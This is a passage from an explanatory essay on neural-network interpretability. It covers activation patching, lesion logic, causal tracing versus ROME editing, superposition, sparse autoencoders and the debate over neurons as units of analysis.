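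| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Intermediate overtakes the right answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Model's written answer starts with the intermediate | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Intermediate overtakes when 12 random neurons are patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models switched from Scar to Simba. The patch typically lowered the right answer's score by 3.7 points and raised the intermediate's score by 4.1. The effects persisted when Yavuz reworded the questions.

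Another control counts against the simple claim that these neurons encode Simba. Yavuz patched the same neurons with activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba. In the median case, this removed between 85% and 92% of the margin, depending on the model. The matching patch removed between 152% and 189%, where anything over 100% means that the intermediate has overtaken the right answer. A good part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar", which almost any unsuitable values will do. For this reason, Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate.

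The selected neurons also don't seem to be a general store for unstated intermediates. When Yavuz patched the neurons selected for one question in a second question, using the second question's own first step, the margin typically fell by only 9% to 18%.

### How many of the neurons it takes

Yavuz also patched every possible subset of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to put Simba ahead in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions a single neuron was enough.

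Often there were two sets with no neuron in common, either of which could put the intermediate ahead on its own. This happened in 3 of the 10 questions that the full group had flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Yavuz established this from the scores, without checking what the models would write. Such pairs were much more common when the model had been unsure to begin with, appearing in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. If Scar is barely ahead of Simba, many small pushes will reverse the order, whether or not the neurons behind them have the same function, so a pair need not mean that the model stores the intermediate twice. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

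### A step, or a competing answer?

Even if the 12 neurons did encode Simba and nothing else, that would not show that the model uses Simba as an intermediate step in reaching Scar. Yavuz copied the activations from a run in which Simba was the *answer*, at the position where the model was about to give it. The neurons may simply make the model more likely to write "Simba", which would explain the result whether or not the model had used Simba to work out who the killer was. The intervention also left all earlier positions unchanged, and the model could have identified the main character there, while it was still reading the question.

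Some results suggest that the intermediate is already a strong candidate before any patching. When Yavuz set a separately selected group of 12 neurons to zero in Qwen, the model named the intermediate in 7 of the 11 questions. Zeros contain no information about Simba, so the information about him must have come from elsewhere in the run. It might be left over from the first step of the reasoning, or it might be there only because the words "The Lion King" are associated with Simba. The models' tendency to answer "Denmark" is also consistent with both explanations.

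A better test would replace the intermediate with another of the same kind. For the question "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", the researcher would replace the model's representation of France with its representation of Spain. If the model uses the country to find the capital, it should now answer "Madrid". If the representation only makes the country's name a more likely answer, the model should output "Spain" or still output "Paris".

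In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did a swap like this on one of Anthropic's Claude models. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Yavuz also cites Arora and colleagues (2026), who studied a similar task about cities, states and capitals. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, and steering those neurons changed the model's output. At least for these questions, such results are much better evidence of a real intermediate than a probe or a shift from Scar to Simba.

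However, Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. A model can apparently take both routes in the same forward pass. Few biochemists had to consider this possibility when they asked whether a compound was on a pathway. For a network, the answer may have to be a proportion, and it may differ from one prompt to the next.

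## Inferring what a part does from what its loss disrupts

An experimenter can remove exactly the intended part, see no recovery afterwards, have every intermediate on record, and still be wrong about what the part does. The mistake comes from an inference so familiar that people seldom write it out:

1. With part X in place, the system does Y.
2. With X removed and nothing else touched, the system no longer does Y.
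3. So in this system, Y depends on X.
4. Whatever Y depends on performs Y.
5. So X performs Y.

If a surgeon's suction tube cuts passing fibres, the second statement is false, because the surgeon has damaged something other than the target. Complete access prevents this, and the third statement then follows. But the conclusion also needs the fourth statement, an unstated premise that is plainly false. Unplugging a radio stops the music, but nobody concludes that the plug was playing it, because people already know roughly how radios work. An investigator who removes a brain region or ablates an attention head usually has no such knowledge.

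### Gregory's howling radio

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory gave a less obvious example. If you take a part out of a radio, the radio may start to howl, but that doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. He was criticizing neurologists who see a symptom after brain damage and infer that the lost region had been preventing it. In the argument above, Y would be "playing without a howl".

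Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the loudspeaker shakes a component of the amplifier, and the shaking turns a hundredth of the output back into input. The amplifier multiplies its input by 200, and the volume control passes on a quarter of the result. Each trip around this loop multiplies a stray noise by 200 × 1/4 × 1/100 = 0.5, so the noise dies away. If someone removes the volume control and joins the loose wires, the multiplier rises to 200 × 1/100 = 2, so the noise doubles on every trip and the radio howls.

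The amplifier and the leak produce the howl, and both were there all along. As Gregory put it, removing a part leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works in a different internal environment. The volume control could be called a howl suppressor because it kept the multiplier below 1, but so could everything else that limits the amplification or the leak, including the padding around the loudspeaker. That label would not help explain how the radio turns a broadcast into sound.

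The zebra finches that lost Nif soon sang normally again, which revealed the mistake. Waiting would not reveal it in the radio, which howls for as long as the part is missing. Better instruments would not help either. An investigator with a perfect removal and a full recording of both radios would still reach the same conclusion if they kept the hidden premise, so the error is conceptual. The recording does contain the information needed to correct it, because it includes the noise growing on each trip around the loop.

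Gregory accepted localization very broadly, agreeing that vision depends on one part of the brain and memory on another. But he doubted that anyone could deduce what each part does by removing it.

### Lesions in a simulated microprocessor

A radio is simple enough to reason about without experiments. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, which has thousands of parts and which engineers fully understand. They wanted to challenge the belief that neuroscience is held back mainly by a lack of data.

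The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in an early Atari games console. Other engineers had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches, connect. They used this wiring map to build a simulation that runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

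Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of one animal. They "lesioned" each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then started each game. If the machine never drew the first frame, they counted that behaviour as lost.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
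| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

By the five-step argument, each of the 186 transistors in the second row is a *Donkey Kong* transistor, a *Space Invaders* transistor or a *Pitfall* transistor. Jonas and Kording drew this conclusion but rejected it as "grossly misleading". Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and one that matters to only one of the three games would probably matter to some untested games too.

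Binary addition shows how a general-purpose part can look specific to one program. A processor adds column by column and carries a 1 when a column overflows. Suppose a fault stops all carrying. The sum 5 + 2 (101 + 010 in binary) needs no carry, so it still comes to 7 (111). But 5 + 3 (101 + 011) now comes to 6 (110) instead of 8. If only *Donkey Kong* happens to need a carry before its first frame, only *Donkey Kong* will fail to start, even though the faulty part isn't specific to that game.

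The result also depends on the replacement value, as it does when ablating part of a network. Jonas and Kording forced transistors on, but forcing them off would have been just as exact a lesion and might have produced a different list of transistors.

The transistor recordings were no easier to interpret. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a neuron in the visual cortex responds to some feature of an image. Jonas and Kording plot five of these transistors and know from the chip's design that none of them is directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that the transistors were simply more active at some stages of the game than at others.

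This study comes close to running the sorting test. The records were complete and the interventions were exact, but the usual inference gave the wrong answer. This misled nobody, because the correct answer was in the engineers' diagrams. A researcher without the diagrams would have found no sign of the error in the lesion results, and would have had to try a fourth game to detect it.

### Whether a processor is a fair stand-in

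Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalizing from the chip to the brain. Brains are analog, do far more in parallel, and evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, where the human brain has hundreds of types of neurons, and it does exactly the same thing every time. They therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains.

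That answer leaves out a difference that matters for localization. A games console plays *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders* depending on the program on the cartridge. The processor can run any program, so nobody should expect it to contain a part for one game. But learning a skill changes an animal's brain itself, and training puts a network's skills into its weights. Some parts of a brain or a network may therefore be specific to one behaviour, as the worm's touch receptors seem to be.

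So the processor is an unusually hard case for localizing a behaviour. One counterexample is enough to refute the hidden premise as a general rule, but it doesn't show how often the rule misleads people who study networks. A language model falls somewhere in between. Training shapes its weights, but the same weights carry out whatever task the prompt sets, much as the chip runs whatever cartridge is in the slot. A head that matters on one set of prompts and not on another could be specialized for the first set, or it could perform a general operation, like carrying a 1 in addition, that only the first set needs.

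The chip is also much more fragile than a language model. About 44% of its transistors stop all three games when forced on, whereas other parts of a language model can compensate for a lost part and hide its importance.

Jonas and Kording think better methods could have succeeded on the chip. They say lesions would have been far more informative if the researchers had controlled exactly which instructions the processor was executing, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They also suggest methods that look for a hierarchy of parts, and say that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for one. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* considers working out what each module does and then using the wiring to assemble the whole, but notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether the brain has a hierarchy like the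 chip's.

These proposals are sensible, and they support the conclusion that the error is conceptual. The simulation already provided all the data an investigator could want. A more specific question or the concept of an adder would have helped, but investigators have to supply those themselves.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Researchers have made a similar leap about where language models store facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that works like a lesion in reverse. The experimenter damages the model's information about a subject, then restores one part of the network at a time to find out which part brings the right answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the procedure with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle:

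1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle" at the start of the forward pass, and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the saved activations at one token, for a few neighbouring layers. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

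The tracing effect is the fraction of the loss that the restored activations make up:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, for example, their tracing effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51.

The average effect over many facts was large for early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues took this as a guide to where facts are stored and designed an editing method, ROME, to overwrite them there.

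ROME treats an MLP layer as a kind of filing system. In its last step, the layer multiplies its list of neuron activations, *k*, by a matrix of weights, *W*, and adds the result to the residual stream. At the last token of "The Space Needle", *k* acts as a label for the tower, and *Wk* is what the layer has on file about it. To move the tower to Paris, ROME first searches for a result *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes the weights so that the old label retrieves the new result. The simplest change that does this is

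new *W* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

where *k*ᵀ is *k* written as a row. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*\*, while a label at right angles to *k* retrieves the same result as before. ROME's actual formula also uses statistics about the labels of other subjects, so as to disturb them less.

ROME works well, but that alone doesn't show that the facts were in those layers. To test whether they were, Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts instead of averages. If a fact is stored where tracing places it, an edit to that fact should work best there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers. They also tried to replace the fact with a false one by editing each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability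 of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing within layers 4 to 9 changed facts successfully.

Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in edit success they could predict.

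| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew which layer they had edited, knowing where tracing had placed the fact added only 0.1 percentage points.

These figures could exaggerate the failure of tracing, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was hardly any variation within most layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also used other editing methods and other editing tasks, for which the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with a second dataset, with the model GPT-2 XL, and when they measured success on rephrased prompts.

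### The search for a link

Hase and colleagues wondered whether tracing would be more useful for some other kind of edit, so they varied the task.

| Task | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model give a chosen false answer |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely |
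| Fact forcing | Make it give the true answer even though the subject is noisy |

Tracing was no real help with erasing a fact either, though that is where knowing the fact's location might be expected to help most. The only notable link was in fact forcing, the task most like tracing, since both involve getting the right answer out of a noisy subject. When the edits were made by fine-tuning, which means training some of the weights further, tracing explained an additional 3% of the variation in this task, compared with about 1.5% in the others. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

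Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a change to one layer can override what others have added.

The loan network from the first section makes this easier to picture. For applicants who activate both neurons, its formula simplifies to

score = 2 × (2 × income − debt) + 1 × (income + debt) = 5 × income − debt

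The penalty for debt comes through neuron 1, the first bracket. Suppose the lender wants to remove the penalty by changing one weight. Lowering the weight on neuron 1 from 2 to 1 gives a score of 3 × income, and raising the weight on neuron 2 from 1 to 2 gives a score of 6 × income. Both edits remove the penalty, but the edit to neuron 2 changes the effect of income less (from 5 to 6, rather than from 5 to 3), even though neuron 2 was not responsible for the penalty.

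*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later strengthened the case against treating successful edits as evidence of location. It presents a method for finding the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at any given place. In one case, edits seemed to strongly support a proposed location, but optimized edits at random places could change the model's behaviour as effectively as adjusting the entire model. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

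Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report results more favorable to tracing. They compared models that fill in blanked-out words in any order with ordinary models of the same size that write from left to right. Averaged over many facts, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token in both kinds of model. In the fill-in models, edits also worked best at that token. The best layers for editing overlapped with those that tracing had picked out but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them. Tracing thus seems to be a fair guide to the general region that matters for a typical fact, although in GPT-J it was not a guide to the best layer for a particular fact.

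The same experiments also show that a failed edit does not necessarily mean the facts are stored elsewhere. In the fill-in models, edits succeeded when the new answer was a single token but became much less reliable for longer answers, such as changing Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami". This happened because Park and Jo had first optimized the edit for a completely blank answer, whereas the model passes through half-filled answers as it writes. Including those half-filled states in the optimization restored much of the lost performance.

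### Three meanings of "localized"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "localized", which people use for three different claims about a fact or a skill.

| Claim | Typical evidence | What the evidence permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational localization | A probe recovers the information from a few units | The information is available in those units | Whether the network uses it, and whether it is also available elsewhere |
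| Causal localization | Changing the activations of a few units changes the behaviour | The behaviour depends on those units, for the inputs and replacement values tested | What the units do, and where an edit would work best |
| Editable localization | Changing the weights in a small region changes the behaviour and little else | That region can be used to control the behaviour | Whether the region produced the behaviour before the edit |

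To claim that a region is special in any of these senses, researchers also have to compare it with other regions of the same size. If an edit that works in one layer would also have worked in twenty others, its success is little evidence that the layer is special.

Even in the loan network, the three claims can be true of different parts. A probe needs both neurons to recover an applicant's debt, which is (2 × neuron 2 − neuron 1) / 3. The penalty for debt runs through neuron 1, but the least disruptive way to remove it is to edit the weight on neuron 2. All three statements are true, so the question of where debt is located has no single answer.

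Anyone who used causal tracing to decide where to edit a model was inferring that a part could be edited effectively because it had a causal effect. They had access to every relevant activation and weight, and the measurements were exact, so experimental limits can't explain the mistake. Complete access did help researchers correct it quickly. Hase and colleagues published their test only a year after Meng and colleagues introduced the method, and could run it on a publicly available model with the same collection of facts.

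### From causal relevance to causal role

Researchers can still learn what a part does by disturbing it, if they look for more than a change in behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's *causal relevance*, which is whether changing it affects the behaviour, from its *causal role*, which is the operation it performs. They recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and working out from it where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same.

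Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and ablating a component H makes it fail. H might identify the state, look up the capital once the state is known, or merely keep later layers in their normal working range. Ablating H would remove the answer "Austin" in all three cases, so the failure can't distinguish them. But the cases should differ in how the ablation affects the intermediate step, Texas, and the model's answers to other questions.

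| Proposed role of H | Representation of Texas after the ablation | Effect of putting the normal representation of Texas back | "What is the capital of Texas?" | "What colour is a ripe banana?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the state | Missing or altered | The model answers "Austin" again | Still correct | Still correct |
| Looks up the capital | Normal | None | Wrong | Still correct |
| Keeps later layers in their working range | Normal | None | Wrong | Probably wrong |

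A probe could check the first prediction, but the second is a better test because it also establishes whether the model uses the representation. If the results fit none of the rows, H may perform several operations, or none of the proposed ones. The predictions assume that the model identifies Texas before it answers Austin. If it relies partly on the direct route from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found, identifying the state will matter less than the first row implies. Later components may also compensate for the loss of H, so researchers may have to hold them at their original activations.

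Neuroscientists have used the same strategy. Hu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait briefly before making a movement. During the wait, neural activity in a frontal area on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. Each side might have maintained this activity by itself, the two sides might have kept duplicate copies, or each might have depended on the other.

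When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to normal once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. These results are consistent with either side being able to maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. The experimenters could distinguish the possibilities because they had tracked the activity after the silencing as well as what the mouse eventually did.

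In a trained network, the experiments on H would take only a handful of forward passes, so complete access makes a proposed role much easier to test, but someone still has to propose the role. The three proposals in the table came from knowing that a person could answer the question in two steps, and from the earlier experiments on songbirds. Someone who had never heard of carrying could watch every wire in the processor as it computed 5 + 3 as 6, and still not know which wire should have held a 1.

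## Choosing which functions and which parts to match

The proposed experiments on component H were based on the assumptions that identifying a state and looking up its capital are separate operations in the model, and that a single component is the kind of part that could perform one of them. Every localization claim pairs a function from one list with a part from another, and investigators usually choose both lists before they examine the system. If the system has no such separate function, or its parts are of a different kind, every possible pairing will be wrong.

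### Gall's list

Gall's 27 faculties were largely traits that people already used to describe one another. He looked for people with an unusual amount of some trait and felt their heads for a bump, because he believed that a strong faculty needs a large organ and that a large organ pushes out the skull. He relied on bumps because he could not watch a living brain at work, and he would not have needed them if he had had perfect recordings.

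The list of functions is harder to judge. A soldier in battle, a child smashing a toy and a drunk starting a fight are all destructive, but their brains don't necessarily share any function that distinguishes them from other people's brains.

Perfect recordings would probably have shown Gall this, because recordings have split up more credible categories than his, including the "vision" that Munk assigned to a single region. If the soldier, the child and the drunk had shared no more brain activity with each other than with a man chopping wood, Gall would have had no region to assign destructiveness to and might have dropped the category.

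The opposite case starts from the fact that brains produce behaviour, so a trait on which people reliably differ must correspond to some difference in their brains. Suppose brains have one region for anger and another for fearlessness, and observers' ratings of destructiveness equal the sum of the two, so that a person with 4 units of anger and 3 of fearlessness is rated 7. The combined activity of the two regions would predict every rating exactly, and silencing either region would make people less destructive. Gall could then claim that the two regions together were the organ of destructiveness.

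Correlates can also arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because they tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Perfect recordings of enough people would eliminate flukes like this one, but the two regions in the example would still correlate with destructiveness because their connection with it is real.

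The sorting test keeps Gall's categories and his rule of inference, roughly that whatever grows with a trait is the organ of that trait. Under that rule, perfect recordings would have given him correlates for his list, so the list was a conceptual error. To discover the error, he would have had to ask whether the same regions also track other traits on his list, such as courage. The recordings would have made that easy to check once he thought of it.

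### From single cells to populations

Neuroscientists have also disagreed about what the parts are. In 1950 the psychologist Karl Lashley held that only basic sensing and movement have their own places in the cortex. In the rest of the cortex, he thought, performance declines with the amount of tissue lost, regardless of location. Lesion studies helped to counter this view, but according to Bechtel, further progress relied heavily on electrodes that record from individual neurons.

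These electrodes also encouraged the idea that the right part to match to a function might be a single cell. If you record from one cell at a time and look for whatever excites it most, you tend to end up with a label for that cell. Hu and colleagues trace the single-cell idea to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when theorists proposed "gnostic" cells, each standing for a familiar object or person, and experimenters reported cells that responded to faces.

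In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed what a group of cells can convey that its members can't. Cells in a monkey's motor cortex fire most when the arm moves in a preferred direction, but they also fire for many other directions. Suppose one cell prefers movement to the right and fires at

30 + 20 × cos(angle from its preferred direction)

spikes per second. It fires at 40 whether the arm moves 60° above rightward or 60° below, so its rate can't distinguish the two. A second cell that follows the same rule but prefers upward movement fires at about 47 in the first case and 13 in the second. The two rates together settle the direction. Georgopoulos and colleagues added up the preferred directions of many cells, weighting each by how strongly the cell responded, and the sum pointed close to where the arm went. They had recorded the cells one at a time, much as earlier researchers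 had, so the advance came mainly from the idea of reading them jointly.

Other steps depended more on new evidence. Brain scanners let researchers see activity across whole regions at once, and in 2001 James Haxby and colleagues could tell from the overall pattern what kind of object a person was looking at, even when they left out the areas that responded most to it. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex, in which Rigotti and colleagues could still decode information about the task from the population of neurons after excluding those that were individually selective for it. More recently, some neuroscientists have studied the path a population's activity follows over time, which requires precise timing and a mathematics of trajectories.

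Experiments have tied face cells causally to the perception of faces, but in 2017 Chang and Tsao found that many of them track a face's position along some axis of variation rather than representing one person. A complete record of the brain would have refuted the claim that only one cell responds to a given face, but it would not have supplied the idea of weighted sums or axes. The verdict on the single-cell view is therefore "mixed".

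### Three features in two neurons

The same problem arises in artificial networks, where it is easy to write out. Suppose two neurons have to signal to later layers whether a passage is in French, contains computer code, or is about cooking. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

neuron 1 = French + cooking

neuron 2 = code + cooking

A later layer can recover all three features from the two activations:

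French = max(0, neuron 1 − neuron 2)

code = max(0, neuron 2 − neuron 1)

cooking = max(0, neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French, as recovered | Code, as recovered | Cooking, as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and cooking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

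Neuron 1 fires for two unrelated features, French and cooking. Researchers call a neuron like this *polysemantic*. The cause here is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns.

The scheme fails whenever two features occur together, as the last two rows show. If each feature appears independently in 1% of passages, they do so in about 3 passages in 10,000. Giving each neuron a single feature and leaving out cooking would fail more often, on every passage about cooking, or 1 in 100. If each feature appears in half of all passages, both schemes fail half the time.

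*Toy Models of Superposition* reports this pattern in small networks trained to fit five features into two dimensions. When many features were present at once, the networks represented only the two most important. When features were rare, the networks represented more of them, with some interference.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible explanations. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons as the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the patterns don't interfere and there are enough neurons to give each feature its own.

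### Units found by a sparse autoencoder

If networks store features as overlapping patterns, researchers might recover those patterns and use them, instead of neurons, as the parts. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. This approach is appealing partly because it doesn't require a list of functions written in advance, like Gall's.

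The tool they used is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a second network trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few ingredients at a time. It has many internal units, called *latents*, each with its own fixed pattern. Given a list of activations *x*, it computes how active each latent should be and adds up the patterns in those proportions, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small:

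loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (penalty for active latents)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second grows as more latents are active, and λ sets its weight. The formula does not include what the original network does with *x* afterwards.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and represent it with just "blue square". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger SAE incurs half the sparsity penalty, so it has the lower loss even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

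Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two trained on a larger model. First they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

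They then trained another SAE on the patterns of a large SAE's 49,152 latents to see whether those could be broken down too, and many could. A latent for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The decomposition is far from complete, as the pieces explained only 55% of the variation in the patterns, but it is good evidence that a larger SAE does not simply get closer to a fixed set of smallest units.

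SAEs trained separately can also learn different features. Hu and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) in which individual features were unstable from one SAE to another, but the subspaces they occupied recurred.

Comparisons with random baselines are more worrying. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions partly constrained to random values. The random versions did about as well on several standard tests, including how interpretable their latents were and how well researchers could use them to edit a model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that SAEs, like several other methods, can also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. An interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a corresponding function. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy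 among the latents.

Some structure may not consist of separate directions. Leask and colleagues mention that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a circle. A point on a circle needs two coordinates, so any one direction captures only part of the circle. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, discusses this limitation for curved representations in general.

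All these researchers had complete access to the activations, but many sets of units describe the same activations about equally well. The choice among them depends on a penalty and a dictionary size that researchers pick. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task, which is sensible for a tool but implies that the SAE has not discovered the network's parts.

### The case for going back to neurons

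In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field should never have given up on neurons. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped popularise such examples but now thinks he misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he found that this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

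Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also revisits the circuit that originally motivated the idea of superposition. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

His evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Activations in this model can be negative as well as positive, so he counts each sign, or *pole*, of a neuron separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing of functions to their growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

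A month later, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in a set of neurons in another Qwen model, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

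Other groups have reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when a question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

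Critics have questioned how much these figures mean. MIT Technology Review quoted Chris Potts of Stanford as saying that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable neurons look depends on the text researchers run through the model. This dependence matters most when predicting behaviour in unusual situations.

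inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the zeroing experiment on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, an explanation with 286,000 items would be hard to use.

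The same study found a possible flaw in the setting that Tigges and colleagues used. Their model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. If the router sends a group only similar tokens, its neurons will look selective regardless of what they compute. In two other models of this type, sorting tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. Nobody has yet run this check on the Qwen model.

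### What would decide between the views

Much of the dispute is about what counts as one job. Cammarata admits that his 90% depends on where he sets the threshold, and a vague enough label can cover almost anything. "V shape" is a good label for the cat-and-car neuron only if other V shapes excite it and cats without the shape don't. So a fair test would have people fix the labels first and then predict the neuron's response to near misses, which are much harder to tell apart than random text. It would apply the same standard to SAE latents and random directions. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure.

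A second test is to examine how later components use earlier neurons. In the example with French, code and cooking, the later layer computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and someone who studied neuron 1 alone would never find a clean signal for French. If superposition is common among neurons, researchers should find many readouts in the weights that combine neurons like this. If they mostly find later neurons using earlier ones according to their individual labels, neurons are the better units.

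The two accounts also differ on what happens when neurons are scarce. Under superposition, more neurons should respond to mixtures of unrelated features. Cammarata predicts broader but coherent categories, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds, and reports seeing this in image classifiers across a 300-fold range of sizes. Repeating the experiment with language models would be informative because these models have to store many more unrelated facts.

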